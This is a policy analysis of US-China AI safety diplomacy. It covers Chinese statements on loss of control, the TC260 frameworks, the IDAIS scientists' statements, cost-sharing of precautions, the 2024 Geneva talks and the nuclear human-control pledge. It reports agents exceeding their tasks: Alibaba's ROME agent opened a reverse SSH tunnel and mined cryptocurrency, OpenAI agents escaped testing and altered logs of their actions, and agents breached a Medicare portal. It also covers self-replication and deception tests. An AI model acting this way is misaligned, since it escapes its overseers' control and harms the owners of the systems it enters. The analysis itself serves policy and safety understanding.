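Chinese leaders' language about loss of control became explicit in 2026. Premier Li Qiang said in Dalian in June that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. In July, Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time and called for constant refinement of "measures to forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).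 MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected statements to show that China is willing to cooperate and left out much evidence to the contrary. On 19 November in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report relayed by Rediff (2026).

It remains unclear how highly the Chinese government ranks the issue. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-linked think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of artificial general intelligence, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the leadership had put AI safety up for discussion but had not made up its mind about it. Xi's July speech suggests that the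 issue has become a higher priority since then, but it does not show that Chinese ministries would interrupt a profitable product because of the risk of losing control.

### OpenClaw and the official view of agents

Chinese authorities had to deal with agents in everyday use early in 2026, when OpenClaw became popular. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model act on a user's computer, with access to files, email and messaging accounts. In February, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured copies could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. In March, CNCERT/CC warned about hidden instructions on web pages, malicious add-ons, and agents that misread a command and delete emails or important data.

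Most of those dangers involve an attacker or a careless user. Only the misread command resembles loss of control, and it would usually be contained. TC260 took a similar approach in a 90-page report on autonomous agents, summarised in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The committee divided an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identified 11 threats across them. It focused on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

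The narrower list may be more useful to a crisis channel than the passages about machines seizing power, because officials in Washington and Beijing can recognise unauthorised tool use even if they disagree about self-awareness. An agent that got around the blocks on Australia's Medicare portal would count as a case of this in either capital. According to Concordia AI, China's AI regulator had also flagged loss of control by September.

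Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which adds another difficulty. Sheehan and Singer call Version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from such models, including flaws that pass from a base model into everything other developers build on it. They find the proposed remedy, a stronger assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying. It would also do little for a foreign victim. If somebody in a third country lost control of an agent running on a Chinese open-weight model, the Chinese developer might have nothing to report to Beijing, while investigators in the United States might identify the model and suspect China. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's engineers analyse the July attack, released its successor GLM-5.3 in stages, an approach that gives a developer some time to find problems in a model before it can no longer recall it.

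### An accident in training and two sets of tests

The clearest Chinese case of an agent exceeding its task comes from a team linked to Alibaba. *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper, describes how the team built ROME, an agent for programming and other computer work, and trained it on more than a million recorded task attempts. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's servers. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals, the researchers compared the times of the alerts with records of the agent's training runs and found that the agent was responsible.

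In one case the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside computer reach back in. In another it had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either. The researchers attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever earns a higher score and can learn unwanted methods as a result. They added safety examples to the training data and tightened controls on the environment in which the agent worked.

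This account takes up a small part of a paper about training methods, and the team did not say how often the violations occurred. Outsiders cannot check the explanation without the logs. Still, the researchers had no obvious reason to embarrass their own project. Like Hugging Face's engineers seven months later, they first guessed that a person was behind the intrusion. They could correct that guess because they had both the firewall alerts and the training records. If the tunnel had ended in an American power company's network, the Americans would have had only the network traffic, which would have come from China and looked like an attack.

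Chinese laboratories also test for such behaviour. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing severe risks from advanced models, and a technical report applied it to more than 20 models in seven risk areas, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. These include self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. The evaluators used a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risks they considered intolerable. In the report's first edition, from July 2025, no model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it.

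Concordia AI announced in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These indices measure what models do in tests, so a higher score does not mean that any model has escaped. Concordia AI also promotes safety work in China, so replication by a body with no stake in the results would be stronger evidence.

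People still cite an earlier experiment as proof that AI can reproduce, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, software for running computer commands and told them to copy themselves. The Llama system produced a separate working copy in 50 per cent of trials and the Qwen system in 90 per cent.

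The title overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers asked for the copying, and the models' files were already on a machine the agents could use. The agents did not have to steal protected files, pay for a server or hide from anyone trying to delete them. It matters that the models had the technical skill to copy files and start a program, but the experiment did not show that they would do so unprompted or survive afterwards. Seven months later, the evaluators using the Shanghai framework found that no model had crossed their red line for self-replication. The two Chinese teams evidently used the same words for different levels of danger.

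### Human control and party control

An American official could be suspicious of all this. The Cyberspace Administration, which guided the framework, also censors the internet, and "keeping AI under control" could mean keeping companies and citizens under control. Parts of the documents support that reading. Version 1.0 lists threats to "ideological security" from AI-generated content, and warns that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare" and to interfere in a country's internal affairs. One of its principles is to safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests. According to Sheehan and Singer, control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far.

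Other passages are hard to explain as censorship. A system can copy itself or acquire computing power without producing any forbidden text, and a circuit breaker is a crude way to police speech. Jiang reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, said the aim of Version 2.0 had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, with humanity's long-term survival at stake. The regulator published Wang's commentary on its website, so the commentary is not independent, but it shows that the regulator was willing to publish this interpretation.

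The political and safety concerns are compatible. Sheehan and Singer describe the party as fearing that AI will escape human control, and therefore the party's control. A government that expects to control everything important in its territory has a particular reason to worry about software that obeys nobody. The political reading better predicts which risks become law first, while the safety reading explains passages that censorship cannot. Which motive is stronger may not matter for an incident channel, provided that Beijing wants to know when an agent is out of control and can make a company stop it.

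Chinese documents use "loss of control" for very different events. In Version 1.0 of the framework, the term covers AI systems in traffic, energy or finance that fail after improper use or an outside attack. In Version 2.0 it also covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is misuse under the definitions given earlier. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS), found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It separates two dimensions of the ordinary word, *shikong*: a thing no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes, or people can no longer operate and manage it.

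Those two dimensions roughly match the two halves of the working definition used here for diplomacy, which would give negotiators a starting point. "Controllable" is harder to translate, because Chinese officials also apply it to technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" appeared in a 2025 essay on national security, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* interpreted this as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. The slogan may have reflected that concern, a concern about American chips, or both. *Anquan*, its first word, means both safety and security. If a Chinese official told Washington that a system was no longer safe and controllable, the American recipient would need to ask whether the system was disobeying its operator, had been hacked, or had broken a content rule.

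### Brakes, but no general slowdown

Chinese policy treats safety as a condition for developing AI faster. TC260's Version 1.0 lists "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" among its first principles, next to the prevention of risk. Ding made the same point when he compared AI development to driving, where reliable brakes allow the car to go faster. The government also expects AI to modernise the economy under its AI+ plan, and Sheehan and Singer judge that the government gives development more weight than risk in words and practice.

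An American proposal to slow advanced AI would meet resistance even from Chinese officials who take loss of control seriously. Version 1.0 lists "technology barriers and export restrictions" by certain countries among the risks to AI safety, because they can cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. It names no country, but the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. To officials in Beijing, a warning about dangerous AI that comes with a request to slow down can look like another way to preserve the American lead. Ding promised that China would not engage in "reckless international competition", but he did not offer to stop competing. A duty to report an incident would require much less of either side than slower development, and officials would have a better chance of agreeing on one if they kept it separate from any proposal to slow down.

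Beijing would also like AI rules to be set somewhere other than Washington. Version 2.0 calls for global AI governance work through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Shortly after the September 2026 summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should play the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In the same answer he called the talks with the United States an "important pathway" and said China was ready to continue them. These positions are compatible because they concern different tasks. The UN gives China many potential allies in a debate over rules, but when an agent is moving through a foreign network, the operator's government has to reach the victim's government within hours, which is too fast for a General Assembly vote.

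## The Shanghai statement by scientists and the argument that the risk is shared

Scientists from China and the West have signed joint warnings about AI since October 2023. They meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), an unofficial series of meetings that four computer scientists started: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the participants focused on AI systems that deceive people and escape their control. Their statement does not bind any government, but it shows how much experts from the two countries can agree on.

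### Who signed and what they asked for

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists about 30 signatories, including all four founders and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics. Several Chinese signatories are close to the state. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and two others work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that evaluates AI and advises on policy. A co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun and Sam Bowman of Anthropic also signed. Nobody from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba or DeepSeek is on the list. People who already worry about extreme risks are more likely to attend such a meeting, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most AI researchers think.

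The signatories wrote that some existing AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They were more cautious about the future, writing that there was increasing evidence that advanced systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", according to Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed. The claim about existing systems was new. In a 2023 text quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the participants had warned only that future systems might escape human control. In IDAIS's March 2024 *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they still wrote that the risks "could increase greatly".

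When the Shanghai participants made the stronger claim, the evidence for it came mainly from tests. The claim is better supported now that agents have altered records of their own actions during a real intrusion, at Hugging Face. In a speech the day after the meeting, Hinton went further than the statement and said that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). The incidents of 2026 fit his claim about goals, but there is little sign that the agents were trying to survive.

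The signatories made three requests. Governments should require developers to test advanced models rigorously, have people deliberately try to make them misbehave, and monitor them before and after release. Countries should agree on "global verifiable red lines", meaning actions an AI system must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety later.

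Monitoring before release is the most practical of these, since OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them. An international body is unlikely to be created soon, given that Trump opposes "globalist regulation".

At the Beijing meeting of March 2024, the scientists wanted to prohibit systems that *can* copy themselves, improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators without human direction. In Shanghai they changed the red lines to prohibit the behaviour rather than the ability. A ban on the ability might have covered the models used in Fudan University's copying experiment, which anyone could already download. Xudong Pan, who led that experiment, signed the Shanghai statement.

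At their Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists proposed international agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, the closest they came to requesting an incident channel. This proposal was not among their three requests in Shanghai. But in the same week as the Shanghai meeting, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several university institutes held a workshop there on early warning and crisis coordination, with participants from industry, universities and international organisations.

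After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Hinton also met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official accounts do not disclose which AI risks the two men discussed. IDAIS mentions no comparable meeting with American officials.

### The London statement of 2026

The scientists turned from loss of control to misuse when they met again at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text of their statement in Chinese and English. The signatories asked states to recognise a common threat from terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who could use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. They said that leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", had a special responsibility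 to coordinate. The statement mentions loss of control only in its last paragraph, as one of the risks ahead.

They predicted that within a year, by April 2027, people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. The summer's incidents do not show whether the prediction is right. The agents at Hugging Face showed considerable hacking ability, but they were running on the computers of one of the world's richest AI companies, with safeguards switched off.

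The shift makes diplomatic sense because, if the danger is a terrorist, neither government has to admit that its own companies are a danger to the other. American and Chinese biosecurity experts took a similar approach at an unofficial dialogue in Beijing in November 2025. The first step they proposed was closer cooperation to prevent misuse by non-state actors, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

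But agreement about terrorists would not settle what either government should do when a leading company's agent escapes. Scientists have kept that problem on their agenda elsewhere. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control.

### How an accident in one country could endanger the other

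In a September 2026 *Foreign Policy* article, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argued that a continuing dialogue is a strategic necessity because the risks of the most advanced models cross borders (Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*). The argument depends on four claims, and the more alarming a claim is, the weaker the evidence for it.

Agents can cross between networks and between countries. American agents got into an Australian government portal and took over a German wiki. No agent moved between the United States and China in these cases or at Hugging Face. But the two countries' networks are connected, and an agent looking for an open server would have no particular reason to avoid one in the other country.

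The second claim is that both countries build AI in similar ways and rely on shared software. The ROME agent in China and OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were all trained or tested on results, and they found methods nobody intended. These two cases make it less likely that the problem is limited to one country's engineers, though they do not prove a common cause.

Organizations in each country also use models from the other, as Fudan did with Llama and Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. The London signatories wrote that the most advanced AI systems can find and exploit flaws in "every major operating system and browser". A flaw in a browser used in both countries endangers both. It is less clear how many power stations or hospitals in the two countries use the same software, and an agent that could break into an office computer at one of these sites might be unable to affect the machinery there.

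There is much less evidence for the third claim, that an accident in one country could do serious harm in the other. The Medicare breach crossed a border but did little damage. According to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests, with no known harm. The London signatories thought AI could help attackers shut down hospitals, water supplies or electrical grids. An agent that could do this for an attacker could in principle do it by accident, but none has done so.

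They also described a shared harm that does not require an agent to cross a border. The Chernobyl disaster, they argued, damaged the nuclear industry worldwide, and an AI catastrophe could destroy public trust in the same way. The analogy may not hold, because people might blame the company or country responsible rather than AI in general. Still, the possibility gives the leading companies in both countries a commercial reason to care about each other's accidents.

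The last claim is that the victim could mistake an accident for an attack. The engineers at Hugging Face and the ROME researchers both made a version of this mistake at first. Bessent seems to take the danger seriously too. According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue with China was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", though he did not say what kind of misunderstanding he meant.

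A mistake by engineers is unlikely by itself to cause a confrontation between governments. States regularly find foreign spies in their networks and usually respond with protests, sanctions or spying of their own. A stray agent that copied some files would probably draw the same response, even if the victim was sure that Beijing or Washington had sent it. The danger would be much greater if the agent disabled something important, such as a power grid or a military network, while the two countries were already close to fighting over Taiwan. No such case has occurred, so the claim that an AI accident could start a conflict remains conjecture, but it is plausible enough to justify a cheap precaution such as a telephone line.

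### The case for staying ahead

Many American officials see AI primarily as a race. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won it, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). In November he described an American lead as the best defence against Chinese models, which follows from that view. Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails to AI because he wanted to preserve that lead. At a UN dialogue on AI governance in the summer, the American representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

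Bessent has a point about defence, because a company that develops the best hacking model first can use it to find flaws and help others repair them before an attacker has an equally good model. The London signatories wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access for this reason, but that works only if the most capable developer cooperates. They also found that safeguards against biological misuse were fragile, particularly on open-weight models, and that developers cannot take these models back after release. These are reasons to worry about misuse of Chinese open-weight models, but they apply equally to American ones.

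An American lead would do less to prevent an American accident such as the one at Hugging Face. A government that believes everything depends on winning also has a reason to shorten the tests that might reveal such a problem. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who had briefed the Politburo, said in Shanghai in July 2025 that rapid deployment may give a company or country a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. Russell told the business newspaper Yicai at the same conference that he hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" (Jin, 2025, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*).

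Much of this disagreement is about how likely an extreme loss of control is, which meetings will not settle soon. If it is very unlikely, an official can reasonably treat Chinese dominance as the greater danger and accept some accidents along the way. But if it is fairly likely, there is little benefit in finishing first, because the winner would have a system it could not control.

Bessent wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and he also leads the talks with it. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that competition had nothing to do with the agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations. The same reasoning applies to using an incident channel to warn about an AI agent that is out of control, as long as the warning does not reveal how to build a better agent.

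### The suspicion in Beijing

Jake Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see a trap in American proposals to limit a capability, though this is only an American's account of their thinking. The suspicion that talk of safety serves to hold China back is reasonable, because if both countries stopped developing AI tomorrow, whichever is ahead would keep its lead.

Some of the scientists' proposals would also affect the two countries unequally. The London signatories considered delays especially important for powerful open-weight models. Such delays would burden the many leading Chinese companies that release their models openly more than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main products are closed. The signatories did not say whether a Chinese power company would count as a trusted defender and receive early access to an American model.

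Yet Yao and Zhang signed the London statement, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms. It is hard to believe that they, or a former vice foreign minister who signed in Shanghai, wanted to help Washington hold China back. The chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, when his company was trying to catch up with its American rivals. Ding Xuexiang's later promise in Davos also resembles the scientists' 2023 request that governments "rein in reckless competition", though he may have got the phrase elsewhere.

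None of these people can promise that an American government would not use safety as an excuse. The best answer to that suspicion is to ask both countries for the same thing at the same time, starting with something that slows neither of them down.

Scientists and governments also have different priorities. Before the UN dialogue in the summer, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Officials can accept the scientists' account of the danger and still spend their money and political effort on something else.

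### Who pays for a precaution

Two governments can agree that an accident would hurt them both and still fail to prevent it. In an example with invented numbers, a precaution costs a country 15 a year and cuts the yearly chance that one of its AI systems causes a major accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The accident would cost each of the two countries 1,000, so the precaution saves each of them an average of 10 a year. Their combined saving of 20 exceeds the cost, but the country that pays for the precaution loses money if it counts only its own saving.

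| Average yearly cost | Country that takes the precaution | Other country | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, without the precaution | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Accidents, with the precaution | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The precaution itself | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total with the precaution | 25 | 10 | 35 |

Without the precaution, each country loses an average of 20 a year, which is 2 per cent of 1,000. With it, each loses 10. The country that pays would spend 15 to save itself 10, so it declines, even though the two countries together would save 20. Its government may fully understand the danger and be honest about it, and still decline because half of the benefit goes to the other country.

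The other country could contribute to the cost, and any payment between 5 and 10 would leave both better off. But Congress is unlikely to pay for safety tests at Alibaba, or Beijing to subsidise OpenAI. More realistically, the two could agree that each will take the precaution against accidents by its own systems. If the costs and benefits are the same for both, each pays 15 and saves 20, half of it from the other's precaution, and so gains 5.

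Under that bargain, a country that secretly skipped its precaution while the other kept its promise would gain 10 and spend nothing. Each country would therefore have a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating, which is why the scientists in Shanghai wanted red lines that others could verify.

The race makes the bargain even harder. Suppose the precaution also delays a country's best models, and its government values the lost lead at 30. The country would then lose 45 in total, more than the 20 that both countries together would save. An official who believes that nothing else would matter if China won would value the lead far above 30. If both countries accepted the same delay at the same time, neither would lose its place, but each would first have to believe that the other was really waiting.

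### What an exchange of information can change

Governments do not know the real numbers, and information from the other country could change their estimates. In the example, a country acting only in its own interest would buy the precaution if it reduced the chance of an accident by more than 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the two countries compared their records of incidents and found that the chance was really 4 per cent and that the precaution would halve it. Each country would then save 20 by spending 15, and would need no promise from the other. They could also find that the danger was smaller than either had feared, and both would then have less reason to act.

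Sharing safety research could also lower the cost of protection. If engineers in one country found a way to provide the same protection for 8 instead of 15, the other country would adopt it out of self-interest. *共同推进人工智能发展和治理* (Cui, Shen and Chen, 2025) reports Hinton's suggestion in Shanghai that countries share research on keeping AI benign. Sharing works best for methods that make a system easier to control without making it more capable, but researchers cannot always separate the two.

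Some information is dangerous to share with a rival. If American researchers discover a flaw in a common browser and tell Beijing before a fix is available, Chinese officials can use the knowledge to protect their own networks or to break into American ones. American officials can do the same with a warning from China. The London signatories said that cross-border arrangements for sharing information about threats were essential, but did not explain how rivals should handle this problem.

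Information also does not change who bears the burden of a precaution and who benefits from it. A government that knows exactly how much harm its precaution would prevent in the other country may still decide not to take it. For both to take such precautions, the two governments would need an agreement and some way to check that each was keeping it.

A warning about an accident already under way is an easier case. It requires far less than redesigning how a company trains its models, and it does not delay the next model. The government that sends it may be embarrassed and may have to reveal something about a company's systems. But the sender also benefits if the other side might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. The two governments could therefore have good reasons to warn each other even if they would never agree to make sacrifices for each other's safety.

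## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the nuclear statement of November 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They later agreed on a second round but never held it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the official talks modest and the nuclear agreement the most significant advance. Distrust alone cannot explain why the talks achieved less than the nuclear agreement, because the same two governments reached both results in the same year.

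### How the talks came about

On 15 November 2023, at a summit near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* lists this as one of the summit's three major agreements, along with the resumption of military contacts and a promise to curb exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The presidents left the subject of the AI talks open. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House referred to "the risks of advanced AI systems", while the Chinese statement was vaguer.

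Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in April 2024 to hold a first meeting. The day before the meeting, American officials stressed that U.S. policies were not negotiable, according to a news agency report in TechCentral (2024). That ruled out any bargain over export controls on advanced chips, which the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss.

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a hotel. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research school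 RSIS, describes the participants as mid-level officials and says both governments had set low expectations.

### What each government reported

The meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Each government published its own summary, or readout. The American readout is the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The table uses two English versions of the Chinese readout, a translation by Geopolitechs and the official version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

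| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the meeting | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair |
| Economic benefits | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Economic and social development |
| Who should lead on global rules | Calls for global consensus; no mention of the UN | The UN, as the "main channel" |
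| Misuse of AI | Concern about misuse, "including by the PRC" | No mention |
| American restrictions on Chinese AI | No mention | A protest against "restrictions and repression" |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The Americans did not specify what misuse they meant, and the Chinese did not name a particular restriction, though RSIS thinks they were protesting export controls.

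Neither readout mentions loss of control, nuclear weapons or a way to report incidents. Yet officials on both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer, according to The Japan Times, and the Americans also raised the danger of runaway AI. The readouts are therefore a poor record of the conversation and better evidence of what each government wanted its public to think the meeting was about. For Beijing, that included American pressure on its technology companies.

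### Why no second round took place

In late August 2024, Wang and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met in Beijing for two days. They agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks, according to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, which gives no date for the talks. The second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025, and the Trump administration did not revive the talks until 2026.

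Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan believes that Chinese officials found loss of control too abstract to be relevant to how China was using AI, and that they expected a slower process than the Americans did. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese officials were as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as unaware of its risks, as they claimed. He thinks China trails the United States because it lacks computing power, not because it has chosen a different goal.

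The Chinese government may not have had a single view. The Cyberspace Administration sent representatives to Geneva, and four months later its standards committee, TC260, published the framework that lists AI seizing control from humans as a risk. So at least some Chinese officials took the idea seriously, even if the diplomats who led the delegation did not.

Analysts disagree about whether the right people attended the Geneva talks. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Asia Society writes that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva and that generalist diplomats and White House staff handled the channel.

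The published lists of participating bodies do not settle the matter. China's list included its science and industry ministries and its economic planning agency, so Singer's description of the delegation seems too simple. The American list included the Commerce Department, which housed the AI Safety Institute but also ran the export controls, so its presence does not prove that anyone who tested models attended.

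Ryan Hass, a former American official now at Brookings, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. Sullivan, whose administration organised the meeting, is less critical. In a January 2026 essay, he concedes that it produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. Hass's explanation fits most of the evidence, since the Americans had publicly ruled out the subject the Chinese most wanted to discuss. Better preparation could have exposed that problem earlier, but would not have removed it.

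Chinese commentators tend to blame American pressure. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), an article in the state-run Global Times, cited experts who said that China was open to cooperation but that American "hegemony" was undermining it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments defined by the United States alone, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. She was writing about future talks, but her objection may also explain why a detailed American presentation on extreme risks got a cool reception in Geneva.

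Accounts also differ on why the channel lapsed after Trump took office. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem interested. Asia Society attributes the lapse mainly to the channel's staffing and to a gap between expertise and authority that it still finds in both governments. This argument has some support, since the AI Safety Institute survived the change of administration under a new name, while Center's post at the State Department did not. But the institute could not have negotiated with Beijing against the president's wishes, so Sullivan's explanation seems stronger for 2025.

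Neither explanation accounts for the nearly five months between the meeting in Beijing and Biden's departure. The approaching election may have given both sides a reason to wait. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS warned that a new Trump administration might suspend them.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, after Trump won the election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point.

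Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Work on it must therefore have begun by about the time of the Woodside summit, six months before Geneva. Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement, but this timing suggests they were at most one step towards it.

Sullivan attributes the delay to both Russia and Beijing's suspicion of American proposals. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. The United States had made its own commitment in 2022 and had been pressing China and Russia to match it. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter pointed out that China had refused only months earlier to sign a text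 from Seoul on AI and nuclear launches, but Sullivan would not speculate about what had changed.

The statement commits the two governments to very little. The presidents affirmed the need for human control but did not promise any action, define human control, or provide for inspections or further meetings. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which goes well beyond the wording. An AI system could conclude from satellite data that missiles are on their way and recommend a counterstrike to a president with a few minutes to decide. If the president approved it, the decision would comply with the statement because a human made it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines, work out more detailed controls, and bring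 in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

The commitment was modest enough to need no verification. Neither government had to give up anything it was known to be planning, and Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. Each government also has a strong reason to keep its word. A leader who let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons would give up the most important power of the office, and a programming error could destroy the country. Unlike the precaution in the earlier numerical example, this one is worth taking whatever the other country does.

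Inspection would also have been very hard to arrange. Sullivan notes that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but have no comparable way to determine everything an algorithm can do. An American demand to inspect the software and procedures of China's nuclear command would probably have ended the negotiations.

A promise without verification is less reliable when one side can gain by breaking it. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites the 2015 agreement in which both governments renounced cyber theft for commercial advantage, and calls it short-lived and unenforceable. The nuclear statement could have the same problem. A government that feared that a first strike would kill its leaders might be tempted to automate retaliation, and the other side might never find out.

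### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two countries also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly in 2024, according to the White House readout from Lima. The American-led resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, passed without a vote in March. China led one in July on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

These were the themes each side had stressed in Geneva, and at the UN each supported the other's theme without having to give up its own. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so this support committed the two governments to little. Still, it suggests that they can cooperate on separate texts even when they cannot agree on the agenda for a single meeting.

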